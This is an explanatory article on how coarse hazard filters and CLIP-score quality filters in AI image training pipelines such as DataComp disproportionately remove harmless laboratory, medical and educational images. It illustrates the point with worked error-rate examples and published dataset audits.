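# How filters for dangerous images remove harmless scientific, medical and educational images from AI training data

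## What is a coarse hazard filter, and why does it remove harmless images?

AI models that interpret or generate images learn from very large collections of pictures, most of them from the public web. Developers can't check billions of pictures by hand, so they run automatic filters over the collection before training. A quality filter removes data that would probably train the model poorly, while a hazard filter removes data that its designers judge dangerous or unsafe. A hazard filter is coarse when it removes images based on their broad subject or appearance (a laboratory, a weapon, a wound) without determining whether they convey dangerous knowledge. A coarse filter therefore also removes many harmless images that share those subjects, a loss called collateral removal.

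### From web page to training set

Most filters keep or drop an image and its accompanying web text together, as an image-text pair. The text is usually the alt text, a short description that a website supplies for screen readers and for browsers that fail to load the image.

DataComp, a benchmark for comparing ways of choosing training data, has a well-documented public pipeline. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DATACOMP*, extracted about 88 billion pairs of image address and alt text from the 2014 to 2022 snapshots of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. They tried to download about 40 billion of the images and obtained 16.8 billion. They then removed around 19% of the pairs for safety, using one classifier for obscene, sexual or threatening text and another for explicit pictures. They also removed near-copies of their planned test images, blurred faces, and drew a random sample,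 which left a pool of 12.8 billion pairs.

Quality filtering came next. The simplest rules required an English caption of more than two words and an image that was more than 200 pixels on its shorter side and not too elongated. A stronger rule used a model called CLIP to check whether the text matched the picture. The team's final release holds 1.4 billion pairs, about a ninth of the pool.

CLIP is a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs. It has two encoders, one for images and one for text, which each turn their input into an embedding, a list of numbers of the same length for both. Training adjusts the encoders until the embeddings of an image and its own text point in nearly the same direction, while those of mismatched images and texts point in different ones. The CLIP score of a pair is the cosine similarity of its embeddings u and v, calculated as u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖).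 It equals 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real pairs score well below 1. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) reports that two large public datasets, LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en, used cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.28.

Alt text is an unreliable basis for such a check. Hong and colleagues cite a survey of the million most popular websites in which 22.1% of home-page images had no alt text, and 10.9% of those that had it used something uninformative, such as the word "blank". A good image can therefore fail the check because its alt text is poor.

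Quality filters can remove far more images than safety filters do. The open pipeline described in *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) reduced 2.9 billion pairs to 103.8 million. A minimum resolution and a minimum aesthetic score (a model's estimate of how attractive a picture is) cut the two largest sources from over 2.8 billion images to roughly 91 million. The safety filters ran later, on a merged pool of 121.1 million, and removed 2.1% of it. A scarcity of laboratory photographs in a finished dataset is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a hazard filter removed them.

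### Scores, thresholds and errors

A hazard classifier assigns each image a score, and the filter removes every image whose score reaches a chosen threshold. Suppose a collection of 1,000 images contains 20 hazardous ones, and the filter removes 50 images, 16 of them hazardous. Its recall, the share of hazardous images that it removes, is 16 of 20, or 80%. Its precision, the share of removed images that are hazardous, is 16 of 50, or 32%. The 34 harmless images it removed are false positives, and the 4 hazardous images it left in are false negatives.

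A lower threshold catches more of the hazardous images and, almost always, more of the harmless ones. Combining classifiers has a similar effect. Aubin and colleagues used a union rule, which removes an image if any one of several classifiers flags it, and accepted some false positives in return for fewer misses. The gain in recall can be considerable. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test of the company's safeguards on prompts written to provoke forbidden images. The image check caught 598 of the 685 generated images that broke OpenAI's policy, a recall of 87.3%. Adding the prompt check raised the total to 658, or 96.1%. The results table doesn't include the number of harmless images blocked, so readers can't weigh the gain in recall against the false positives.

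### Three reasons to drop an image

Developers discard images for three reasons. An image may be of poor quality (tiny, blurred, watermarked or mismatched with its text). It may be unsafe to show, as with nudity and gore. Or it may contain dangerous knowledge, meaning information that would help someone cause serious harm.

Most of the image filters that developers have described serve the first two purposes. The filters that *MindVL* (2025) lists for one image-and-text model score aesthetics, pornography and violence, watermarks and CLIP similarity. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, describes filters for personal data and for sexual and similar "not safe for work" content, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future training runs. Filters on finished products have a similar emphasis. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) tested two commercial models on emotionally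 charged photographs. GPT-4.1 blocked only nudity and explicit sexual scenes, while Gemini 2.5 Flash also blocked severe gore.

The large training set for the safety classifier in *SAFEVISION* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) also has a label that covers weapons but none for laboratories. Its labels are hate, violence, sexual content, crime, weapons and substance abuse, self-harm, animal cruelty, disasters and politics.

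The third purpose is newer for images and comes from work on text. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons before training a language model. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) had already listed such weapons among the targets of the company's training-data filters, but it listed explicit content as the target for image-generation datasets.

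The clearest published case of filtering images for dangerous knowledge happens after training, when people use the model. Before releasing ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, OpenAI tried prompts meant to elicit pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice make biological toxins. A bioweapons expert found that a few of the results were accurate enough to potentially help. OpenAI then wrote an image-specific version of its biological-risk policy, tested its monitor on 772 images in that risk category, and applied the policy to all user inputs and the system's outputs. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), the company kept this arrangement in September as a precaution, although the newer models had not reached its threshold for high biological capability.

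Outsiders can't easily tell whether any leading company also removes laboratory-like pictures from its training data. The Images 2.5 card mentions classifiers for "harmful or sensitive content" in training data and gives sexual material involving minors as its example. The training-data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is less detailed. It describes a filtering pipeline that, among other things, reduces personal information. Either description could be accurate with or without a filter for dangerous knowledge.

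### One photograph, three filters

An invented but ordinary example is a photograph on a college's admissions page. It shows a student in goggles and a lab coat at a fume hood, a ventilated cabinet with a sliding glass front that draws vapours away from the person working at it. A flask, a clamp and some tubing are behind the glass.

The quality filter uses the picture's dimensions, its caption and its CLIP score. If the alt text is "chemistry student working at a fume hood", the pair satisfies DataComp's caption rule and will probably get a good CLIP score, but if the alt text is a camera file name, the pair fails and the filter removes the picture for reasons unrelated to chemistry. An aesthetic filter like the one in MONET might also remove the picture for its flat fluorescent lighting.

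A nudity and violence filter responds to bare skin, sexual poses, blood and injury. The student in the picture is clothed and unhurt, so the filter gives the picture a low score and keeps it.

Suppose a developer worried about chemical weapons adds a laboratory filter. The quickest way to build it would be to train a classifier to separate pictures of laboratories, labeled "hazardous", from everyday web pictures, labeled "harmless". The classifier will pick up whatever distinguishes the two groups, such as glassware, gloves, white coats, and steel and glass cabinets. The admissions photograph has nearly all of these, so it gets a high score and the filter removes it, although a viewer would learn nothing from it about making a weapon. The classifier has correctly identified a laboratory, which is what it was trained to do.

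### Why appearance is a poor guide to danger

The same flask can serve a school lesson, a hospital test or a crime. The difference lies in the substance, quantity, procedure and purpose, and a photograph rarely shows any of them. Raising the score at which the filter removes a picture does not solve this, because the score measures how closely the picture resembles the laboratories in the filter's training examples. A bright, tidy teaching laboratory may resemble them more closely than a criminal's improvised one, so a higher threshold could let through the picture of the criminal's laboratory while still removing the picture of the teaching laboratory.

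The design of many classifiers adds to the difficulty. Gadre and colleagues trained their filter for explicit images on CLIP embeddings, which saves a lot of computing because quality filtering needs the embeddings anyway. But two photographs with almost identical embeddings will get almost identical scores, however different their circumstances. Xu and colleagues similarly argue that traditional image classifiers learn visual features without reasoning about what a scene means.

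Better reasoning would help only where the relevant facts are available. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for image moderation under changing rules, includes a sample policy for medical research that blocks exposed genitalia unless the image comes from a medical or educational context. A filter applying that policy needs to know the context to distinguish an anatomy plate from a similar picture that should be blocked. Building a corpus removes most of that context, because it discards the surrounding web page and keeps only an address and perhaps a few words of alt text with the picture. OpenAI acknowledged a version of this problem in the GPT-4o card, writing that filtering pretraining data cannot by itself deal with "nuanced and context-specific harms".

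Small models can miss even dangers that are visible in a laboratory photograph. *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that, on real laboratory photographs, a version of the Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters raised no false alarms but found only 8% of the hazards. Special training increased that share to 31%. These were accident hazards, not misuse, and an intention to misuse equipment is even less visible in a photograph. Larger models may well do better, but a filter for billions of images has to use little compute per image, so the small models are the relevant ones.

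A coarse laboratory filter may also respond to the wrong features of an image. The pictures that worried OpenAI's expert were dangerous because of the accurate information in them. An infographic can convey a procedure in boxes, arrows and text without showing a beaker, so a classifier that responds to beakers could keep it and remove the image of the student at the fume hood.

### The nearest experiments

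No published experiment appears to have trained one model on a full image corpus and another on what remained after a laboratory filter, then compared the models' scientific skill. The claim that filtering reduces this skill is therefore an inference from related measurements.

The closest of these is *Pristine Models* (Rajan, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which used a vision-language model to tag images in CC12M, a public set of about 12 million web images, that contained anything from eleven categories. Six categories were sensitive because of safety or ownership: firearms, bladed weapons, children, fictional characters, famous artworks and landmarks. The other five, including dogs and denim, were harmless and were used to test whether the method worked on arbitrary subjects. About 38% of the images received at least one tag. An image generator trained without the tagged images did worse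 on prompts unrelated to the eleven categories. It scored 79.30 on DPG-Bench, a test of how faithfully an image follows a detailed prompt, compared with 84.21 for the model trained on the full set.

Rajan and colleagues attribute the drop to what else was in the removed pictures. From a photograph of a rifle on sand, a model can also learn about light, shadow, texture and how objects rest on surfaces. In a smaller experiment on ImageNet, a labelled collection of object photographs, they trained one model only on dogs and a few close relatives, then asked for images of dogs made of bronze, moss and other materials that were common in the withheld pictures but rare among the dogs. The restricted model scored 0.69 for similarity to reference images, compared with 0.77 for the model trained on everything. The same may apply to laboratory images, since pictures of glassware also show how liquids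 curve, how scales look and how instruments fit together. But the CC12M comparison did not hold the number of training images fixed, so some of the loss may come from having 38% less data. The test also measured image generation and included no scientific tasks.

In *No Safe Dose*, by contrast, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator with and without the 1.2% of pictures that a safety classifier had flagged in a corpus of 7.94 million, most or all of them synthetic. Weapons made up 37.5% of the flagged pictures. Removing all the flagged pictures lowered the share of unsafe outputs from 20.6% to 16.6%, mostly under prompts designed to provoke such outputs, and left general quality unchanged within the precision of the tests. The main quality score, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is better when lower, was 27.9 before filtering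 and 28.1 after.

The two findings are compatible. One filter removed more than a third of the corpus, while the other removed about one picture in eighty. The quality tests in the second experiment also used captions from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. Kitchens, streets and animals dominate that collection, so a model could lose most of what it had learned about fume hoods without changing its average score.

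## How can a filter with a low error rate empty out one field?

The overall false positive rate of a hazard filter is the share of all harmless images that it wrongly removes. Because this rate is an average over the whole corpus, a small field barely affects it. A filter can remove a third or even all of the laboratory photographs while its overall false positive rate stays well below 1%.

### The overall rate is a weighted average

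Sort the harmless images of a corpus into fields, so that each image belongs to exactly one. Let wᵢ be field i's share of all the harmless images and fᵢ the false positive rate within that field. The overall false positive rate F is then

F = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

A field with 0.2% of the harmless images adds only 0.2 percentage points to F even if the filter removes every image in it. The most a field could have lost is F/wᵢ, capped at 100%. If F is 0.16% and a field's share is 0.2%, that field could have lost up to 80% of its images.

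Error rates can differ widely between groups. *Metadata-Based Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2020) describes a classifier that scores file paths, the names of files and their folders. In a test with the threshold at 0.5, it wrongly flagged 3% of harmless Windows paths and 24% of harmless Linux paths. In a collection with 99 harmless Windows paths for every harmless Linux path, the overall rate would be 3.2%, close to the Windows rate.

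Medical imaging researchers call this problem hidden stratification. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro (2019) point out that large subsets of cases can dominate measures such as accuracy, which hides poor results on small subsets. They found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

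### A billion images and two million laboratories

The numbers in this example are invented. A corpus has 1 billion images. Of these, 2 million show laboratories, and 1,000 of the laboratory images are hazardous. The filter catches 95% of the hazardous images. It wrongly removes 0.1% of ordinary images and 30% of harmless laboratory images.

| Group | Images | Share removed | Images removed |
|---|---|---|---|
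| Ordinary | 998,000,000 | 0.1% | 998,000 |
| Harmless laboratory | 1,999,000 | 30% | 599,700 |
| Hazardous laboratory | 1,000 | 95% | 950 |
| Whole corpus | 1,000,000,000 | 0.16% | 1,598,650 |

Laboratory images make up 0.2% of the harmless images but 38% of the false positives. The filter's overall false positive rate would be 0.10% if it made no mistakes on laboratory images and 0.30% if it removed all of them. Even in the second case, the developer could accurately report that the filter had kept 99.7% of harmless images.

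The filter removes about 631 harmless laboratory images for each hazardous one, mainly because hazardous images are so rare in the field, which has 1,999 harmless images for each hazardous one. Axelsson (1999) made the same argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* about software that watches for break-ins to computer systems, where the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for a detector. To remove no more harmless laboratory images than hazardous ones, the filter in the example would need to cut its error rate within the field from 30% to about 0.05%.

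Real image filters also remove many harmless pictures to catch a few bad ones. *DiffusionDB* (2022), a public collection of AI-generated images, comes with scores from a detector of sexual content. In a test on 5,000 images that its creators labelled by hand, the detector caught 97% of the sexual images, but only 31.5% of the images it flagged were sexual. With the same error rates, that second percentage would be even lower in a collection where sexual images were rarer.

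The losses can also be uneven. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, the company's filters for violent and sexual pictures removed roughly 5% of the training data for DALL·E 2, an image generator, and most of the removed images did not break its content policy. The word "woman" became 14% less frequent in the captions, compared with 6% for "man". Some of that gap may reflect correct removals, since OpenAI suspected that the data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men. It also suspected its classifiers were biased.

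### Several classifiers at once

Developers often combine classifiers, as Aubin and colleagues did with their union rule, which removes an image if any classifier flags it. For example, three classifiers might each wrongly flag 10% of a field's harmless images, with independent errors, so that an error by one doesn't change the chance of an error by another. A union rule would then keep 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, of those images and remove 27.1%. A majority rule, which removes an image if at least two classifiers flag it, would remove 2.8%. A rule that requires all three to flag an image would remove 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

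The agreement rule has lower recall than the union rule. If each classifier catches 80% of the hazardous images, again independently, the union rule catches 99.2% of them and the agreement rule catches only 51.2%.

The assumption that errors are independent is often wrong. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* explains that medical researchers commonly make it because it simplifies the mathematics and because test manufacturers typically don't report how their tests depend on each other. Image classifiers trained on similar pictures are likely to make some of the same mistakes, such as flagging the same glassware. If all three made exactly the same mistakes, the union rule and the agreement rule would both remove 10% of the field. Correlated errors therefore make a union rule remove fewer of the field's images than the independent calculation suggests, and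 an agreement rule remove more.

For two classifiers with false positive rates a and b, and a correlation ρ between their errors on harmless images, the losses are:

- union rule: a + b − ab − ρ√(a(1−a)b(1−b))
- agreement rule: ab + ρ√(a(1−a)b(1−b))

*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) works through a medical case in which patients took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. A single test gave a false alarm for 9.9% of the patients without cancer. Counting a patient as positive if either test was positive would have raised that to 18.9% if the errors were independent, and to 14.4% if they had a correlation of 0.5. The actual figure was 13.6%. Independence would also have meant that the second test raised the share of cancers found from 90% to 99%. It found no additional cancers, although the study had only ten cancer cases.

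Safety classifiers for images also agree more often than chance would predict. Friedrich and colleagues ran three further classifiers on the 7.85 million images that their first one had judged safe. Individually, the three flagged about 2.1%, 1.2% and 12.5% of the images. If their decisions had been independent, about 15.4% of the images would have received at least one flag and 0.003% would have received all three. The actual figures were 14.7% and 0.09%. The share with at least one flag was close to the prediction because one strict classifier supplied most of the flags, but unanimous flags were roughly thirty times as common as predicted. Some of those unanimous flags were probably correct, since classifiers have good reason to agree when an image shows a real hazard.

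More accurate classifiers may not make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the answers of many language models. In one of its datasets, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% expected by chance. The overlap was greater between accurate models and between models with the same developer or underlying architecture. Image classifiers built on the same CLIP embeddings may fail together for a similar reason.

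### Quality filters and hazard filters in succession

Images usually have to pass a quality filter as well. DataComp's CLIP filter kept only the 30% of image-text pairs with the highest scores, according to Hong and colleagues.

Suppose that, in a hypothetical field, a quality filter alone would pass 15% of the images and a hazard filter alone would pass 70%. If the two filters act independently, 0.15 × 0.70 = 10.5% of the field's images remain. About 30% of ordinary images remain, because their pass rates are 30% and 99.9%. The field's share of the corpus therefore falls by about 65%, to 10.5/30 = 0.35 of what it was. If the field were the 2 million laboratory images from the earlier example, about 210,000 would remain in a corpus of about 300 million.

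The quality filter reduces the field's share more than the hazard filter does. It halves that share by itself, and the hazard filter then removes 30% of the field's remaining images. The number of images each filter removes also depends on their order. The hazard filter removes 30% of the field's images if it runs first but only 4.5% if it runs second, because the quality filter has already removed most of them. The fact that a late filter removes few images is therefore weak evidence that it is lenient.

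Multiplying the pass rates can also give the wrong answer, because the same features may affect both filters. A sharp, well-captioned photograph of a fume hood could easily get a high CLIP score and a high hazard score. In the worst case, the 30% of the field that the hazard filter flags includes all of the 15% that the quality filter would keep, so no images remain. In the best case, the hazard filter flags only images that the quality filter would have dropped, and the full 15% remain.

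A drop in a field's share of the training data matters as well as the drop in its number of images, because an image generator tends to reproduce the proportions of its training data. OpenAI illustrates this with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If filters remove 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, two-thirds of the remaining pictures show cats, and a model trained on them would probably generate cats more often than dogs. How much skill a model loses depends instead on how many of the removed pictures it needed.

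### Lowering the threshold

A developer can lower the filter's threshold to miss fewer hazardous images. OpenAI favoured recall over precision for DALL·E 2, reasoning that it is much easier to teach a model more later than to make it forget. The share of a field's harmless images that a lower threshold removes depends on how close their scores are to those of hazardous images.

The billion-image example can show this if the scores of ordinary images, harmless laboratory images and hazardous images are also assumed to follow bell curves of the same width. The error rates already given then determine the distances between the three curves, and the losses can be calculated for each new threshold.

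| Recall | Hazardous images removed | Harmless laboratory images removed | Ordinary images removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 800 | 9% | 0.005% |
| 95% | 950 | 30% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 990 | 56% | 0.8% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 82% | 5% |

Raising recall from 95% to 99% catches 40 more hazardous images and removes about 525,000 more harmless laboratory images, or roughly 13,000 for each extra hazardous one. At 99% recall, the filter has removed more than half of the field's images but less than 1% of the corpus. Real scores won't follow such neat curves, but wherever the two groups' scores overlap, lowering the threshold will remove more harmless images.

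*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced measures of such overlap for classifiers of abusive comments. One is the probability that a random harmless comment from a particular group scores lower than a random abusive comment from outside the group. When this probability is 1, some threshold separates the two kinds of comment perfectly, even if the group's harmless comments score somewhat higher than other harmless comments. When it is lower, a threshold that suits the rest of the data produces false positives in the group. In the invented example, a harmless laboratory image scores below a hazardous one about 94% of the time, yet the field loses 30% of its harmless images at 95% recall.

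Lowering a classifier's threshold can raise the false positive rate much more for one group than for another. With the file-path classifier, lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.5 would raise false positives from 2% to 24% for Linux paths, but only from 0.5% to 3% for Windows paths.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) describes a classifier that separates medical documents from the rest of a text corpus. It ranks a random medical document above a random non-medical one about 98% of the time. At a high threshold, which selected 5% of the text, 94% of the selected documents were medical, but they made up only 51% of all the medical documents. If medical and other documents are of similar length, about 9% of the corpus is medical (0.05 × 0.94 / 0.51). The filtered training runs left out the top-scoring 20%, so more than half of the removed text can't have been medical. *Shaping capabilities with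 token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports a similar experiment, in which removing individual medical words and word fragments made a model slightly worse at biology, which is close to the classifier's boundary, but not at more distant subjects.

According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, OpenAI later relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent imagery and relied more on specific filters for categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. This enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against generating images of women, which the broad filters had disproportionately removed.

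## What did CLIP-score filtering keep and drop in DataComp?

CLIP-score filtering keeps an image-text pair when CLIP's embeddings of the image and the text are similar enough. It has no rule about subject matter, but in DataComp it kept some groups of images several times as often as others. Outsiders could measure this because DataComp's data are public, which is rarely true of the data behind commercial models. They compared languages, countries, websites and the people pictured, but not scientific fields, so any conclusion about laboratory or medical images is partly inference.

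The main results date from 2023 and 2024. CLIP scores were still in use in 2025, for example in the *MindVL* filters. LAION's *OpenCLIP DataComp* page, which offers models trained on DataComp, was updated in October 2025.

### How DataComp tests a filter

DataComp, a benchmark by Gadre and colleagues, fixes the model, the training code and the amount of computing, and lets participants change only the training data, whereas most AI benchmarks fix the data and let researchers change the model. Participants choose a subset of a pool of image-text pairs called CommonPool, train a CLIP model on it from scratch and run the model on 38 test sets. The pool comes in four sizes, from 12.8 million pairs to 12.8 billion. A training run takes about 4 hours on one graphics processor at the smallest size, and 81 hours on 512 of them at the largest.

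Training always processes as many pairs as the pool contains, however many the participant removed, so filtering reduces the variety of the data without shortening the training. Training on the whole of the largest pool uses each pair once, while training on the best-scoring 30% uses each pair about 3.3 times.

The tests are zero-shot, meaning the model is not trained for them. To classify a picture, it compares the picture's embedding with embeddings of the possible class names and picks the closest match. The best-known test is ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, mostly everyday objects and animals. Others use satellite images or images of tissue samples that may contain cancer.

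Gadre and colleagues tried CLIP-score cut-offs that kept between 1% and 90% of the pairs, and keeping about 30% worked best. Their best filter overall also required pictures to resemble something in ImageNet. They sorted the pool's images into 100,000 clusters of similar embeddings, found the cluster nearest to each ImageNet training picture, and discarded every image outside those clusters. The table gives the results for the largest pool, as scores out of 100. VTAB is a group of 13 varied tests.

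| Training data | Pairs kept | ImageNet | VTAB | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 12.8 billion | 72.3 | 61.1 | 62.1 |
| Top 30% by CLIP score | 3.8 billion | 76.4 | 64.3 | 65.0 |
| CLIP score and ImageNet resemblance | 1.4 billion | 79.2 | 65.2 | 66.3 |

DataComp's headline gain of 6.9 points on ImageNet comes from the combined filter, and the CLIP score alone accounts for 4.1 of those points. The second condition, which selects images that resemble those in ImageNet, added the other 2.8 points but only 0.9 points on VTAB. ImageNet has classes for beakers, lab coats and Petri dishes, so this condition probably keeps some laboratory photographs. It is less likely to keep tissue slides or engineering drawings, which resemble very little in ImageNet.

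### Did the gains extend to scientific images?

Three of the 13 VTAB tests listed in *T-MARS* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) use scientific or technical images: PatchCamelyon (tissue samples), and EuroSAT and RESISC45 (land pictured from above). The combined filter raised the VTAB average by 4.1 points, but these three tests may not have improved. The average would have risen by the same amount if their scores had stayed the same and the other ten had each gained 5.3 points.

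ImageNet accuracy is a poor substitute for results on individual tests. Across the filters that Gadre and colleagues tried, it had a correlation of 0.99 with the average of all the tests, but its correlation with individual tests varied widely and was sometimes negative. Where the correlation was close to zero, the models often did little better than guessing. Such a test can't show whether a filter helped or hurt, because a model that is guessing would get the same score even if the filter had removed every relevant picture. The averages therefore don't establish that filtering helped with pathology or satellite images.

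The best cut-off also depends on the test. With the pool of 1.28 billion pairs, keeping the top 50% instead of the top 30% lowered the ImageNet score from 57.8 to 54.8, but barely changed the VTAB score (53.8 and 53.9) or the average of all the tests (52.9 and 52.8). So a developer who cared more about varied tests than about ImageNet could have kept two-thirds more data with almost no loss in performance on them. This didn't hold in the pool of 128 million pairs, where the same change lowered the VTAB score from 33.8 to 32.2.

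Keeping a random tenth of the 1.28 billion pairs lowered the ImageNet score by 3.3 points, while the average of the 38 tests rose slightly, from 43.7 to 44.2. At that scale, a model can lose most of its training images without much harm if every kind of image loses the same proportion, but CLIP-score filtering removes some kinds more than others.

### Which groups passed the filter?

Hong and colleagues repeated the CLIP-score step on the smallest pool, of 12.8 million pairs. They set the threshold at 0.243, which kept the top 30%, or 3.84 million pairs. Then they calculated pass rates for different groups. CommonPool has no labels for the people or places in its images, so the researchers inferred the groups from words in the captions, automatic language detection, face-analysis software and website addresses.

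| How the pairs were grouped | Highest pass rate | Lowest pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Identity word in the caption | about 70% | about 30% |
| Language of the caption | 48% (English) | about 0% |
| Country hosting the website | 43% (India) | 10% (Japan) |
| Category of website | 65% (stock photos) | 15% (social networks) |

English captions passed the filter more often than captions in other languages. They were 35.5% of a random sample of 100,000, and 48% of them passed. No other common language had a pass rate above 35%. If the whole sample passed at the usual 30%, English made up about 57% of the surviving captions, and captions in other languages passed at an average rate of about 20%. Hong and colleagues expected English to do best because CLIP was trained on English captions. A sharp photograph of a centrifuge on a Japanese university's website, with an accurate Japanese caption, would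 therefore be at a disadvantage because of the caption's language.

The identity words came from an earlier audit of text filters. Captions with the words "gay", "lesbian", "transgender", "homosexual", "Christian" and "Latinx" had some of the lowest pass rates, while 61% of captions that mentioned a woman or women passed. The lowest rates, at about 30%, are below the 48% pass rate for English captions, which is the fairer comparison because captions with these words are presumably mostly English. They are no worse than the rate for the pool as a whole. Similarly, a 35% pass rate for English captions about chemistry would be higher than the rate for the whole pool but lower than the rate for other English captions.

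Some of the audit's groups were very small. Captions with both an Asian and a Christian keyword had a pass rate of 17%, compared with 73% for those with a European and a Christian keyword, but Hong and colleagues reported any such combination found in at least ten pairs. In a group of ten, a single pair changes the pass rate by ten percentage points. Laboratory photographs would not have this problem if they made up 0.2% of the pool, as in the earlier invented example, because a sample of this size would contain about 25,600 of them.

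### Exclusion amplification

To compare men and women, Hong and colleagues ran Amazon's face-analysis service, Rekognition, on 100,000 images. It found exactly one face in about 11,000 of them. Before filtering, the images it labelled male outnumbered those it labelled female by 42.1%. After filtering, the gap grew to 63.9%, because the pass rate was about 3.8 percentage points higher for images labelled male.

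Hong and colleagues call this pattern exclusion amplification: a group that is already scarce in the raw data loses a larger share of its images than a common group does. If groups A and B start with n_A and n_B images and have pass rates p_A and p_B, the ratio between them after filtering is

(n_A / n_B) × (p_A / p_B)

The Rekognition figures imply pass rates of roughly 29% and 25%. The second fraction is therefore about 1.15, so this modest difference in pass rates raises the ratio from 1.42 to 1.64.

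A second method gave a similar result for gender. Hong and colleagues compared the CLIP embeddings of the same faces with those of photographs of people who had reported their own gender and race. The filter passed 27.6% of the male group and 24.9% of the female group, so the male group went from being 26% larger than the female group to 39% larger. Between the ages of 40 and 69, 20% to 24% of the images that Rekognition labelled female passed, compared with 28% of those it labelled male, but under the age of 20 the female group had the higher pass rates.

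The pattern has exceptions. White faces made up 66.8% of the sample by the second method, but passed less often than Black or Latino faces. India had the highest pass rate of any country in the audit, although pairs from websites hosted in Western countries generally passed more often. Scarcity in the raw data therefore suggests that a scientific field may have a low pass rate, but doesn't determine it.

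Hong and colleagues caution that their results are not causal, because they did not test whether an image's score changes when only its group is changed. Some groups may appear more often on websites that write good alt text, in which case even an unbiased filter would favour them. The inferred labels are also unreliable, since face-analysis software makes more errors on some groups than on others. Whatever the reason for the differences, a model trained on the filtered data gets fewer images of the groups with low pass rates.

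The composition of training data can also affect the finished model. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) links bias in image-and-text encoders to their training data. That finding is about bias, though, and training data may affect a model's knowledge of chemistry or anatomy differently.

### Education, health and science websites

The part of the audit most relevant to science and teaching groups images by type of website. Hong and colleagues randomly selected 100,000 websites and got categories for 94,428 of them from Cloudflare, a web security and content delivery company. These sites supplied about 400,000 image-text pairs. Education and technology were among the five most common categories.

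Stock photo sites had the highest pass rate, about 65%, and the next category was 20 points lower. Social networks had the lowest, about 15%. The rates for education, health, science and technology sites must therefore lie between roughly 15% and 45%. The average for all pairs was 30%, so this range is too wide to show whether the filter favoured these sites. Before any hazard filter ran, a category's share of the data would halve at a pass rate of 15%, as in the earlier hypothetical example of two filters in succession, and grow by half at 45%.

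Even an exact pass rate for each website category would tell us little about particular kinds of picture, because sites contain a mix. A university's website has portraits, logos and campus views as well as micrographs, and a stock photo site has many pictures of models posing in lab coats. Pass rates can also vary within a category. The news and media category as a whole had a below-average pass rate, while a selected group of popular news sites did better than average.

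The filter kept some teaching material. Teachers Pay Teachers, a marketplace where teachers sell lesson materials, was among the 20 large websites with the highest pass rates, which ranged from about 60% to 85%. Many of its images are worksheets. If its science worksheets did as well as the rest of the site, they were at least twice as likely to pass as an average image-text pair. The filter evidently has no general tendency to remove educational images.

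Stock photos may make laboratories look well represented in the filtered data, even if few of the pictures show how people do the work. A staged picture captioned "scientist holding test tube" should get a high CLIP score because its caption names what it shows. A photograph from a working laboratory is more likely to have a caption such as "Figure 3b" or "our new setup". Hong and colleagues did not test whether the filtered data has this pattern.

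Captions that contained "technology" and a word for men passed the filter more often than captions that contained "technology" and a word for women. "Technology" was one of the 20 common words with the largest differences in that direction, which ranged from about 10 to 20 percentage points. So the pass rate for a technical subject can depend on whether the caption mentions men or women.

The CLIP score is also a poor hazard filter. DataComp removed the unsafe material it could detect before pairs entered the pool, but 4,104 of the categorised pairs came from websites that Cloudflare classed as unsuitable for work. The CLIP-score filter kept 1,038 of these, or 25%, not far below its overall rate of 30%.

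### Why a good technical picture can get a low score

An image-text pair can get a low CLIP score either because its text is wrong or because CLIP failed to match an accurate caption to the picture.

CLIP-score filtering risks dropping images with specialist captions. "Purple-stained tissue under a microscope" describes visible things in ordinary words, but a pathologist would be more likely to write "invasive ductal carcinoma, H&E, 40x", which gives the disease, the stain and the magnification. The second caption is more informative, but CLIP can score it highly only if it has learned what those terms look like. The low pass rates for captions in other languages show how much the score depends on familiar wording. Numbers and codes may also lower the score, since they may not match anything in the picture. *Devil in the Number* (2023) describes a filter that masks part of the caption and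 recalculates the CLIP score, so that a few words have less influence on the result.

The subject of an image may also be too rare in CLIP's training data. OpenAI has not released those data, so nobody outside the company can check how many micrographs or circuit diagrams they contain. Hong and colleagues suggest that a CLIP filter may favour pairs similar to those it learned from, and so in effect tend to reproduce its own training set. They advise strongly against using OpenAI's CLIP to build future datasets, partly because OpenAI never designed it as a filter. The near-chance results on some DataComp tests suggest the same problem. A CLIP model that can't match a type of picture to the right class name is unlikely to score good captions for such pictures above bad ones. However, DataComp's models were not OpenAI's CLIP, and many were small, so OpenAI's model may have been better at the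 same tasks.

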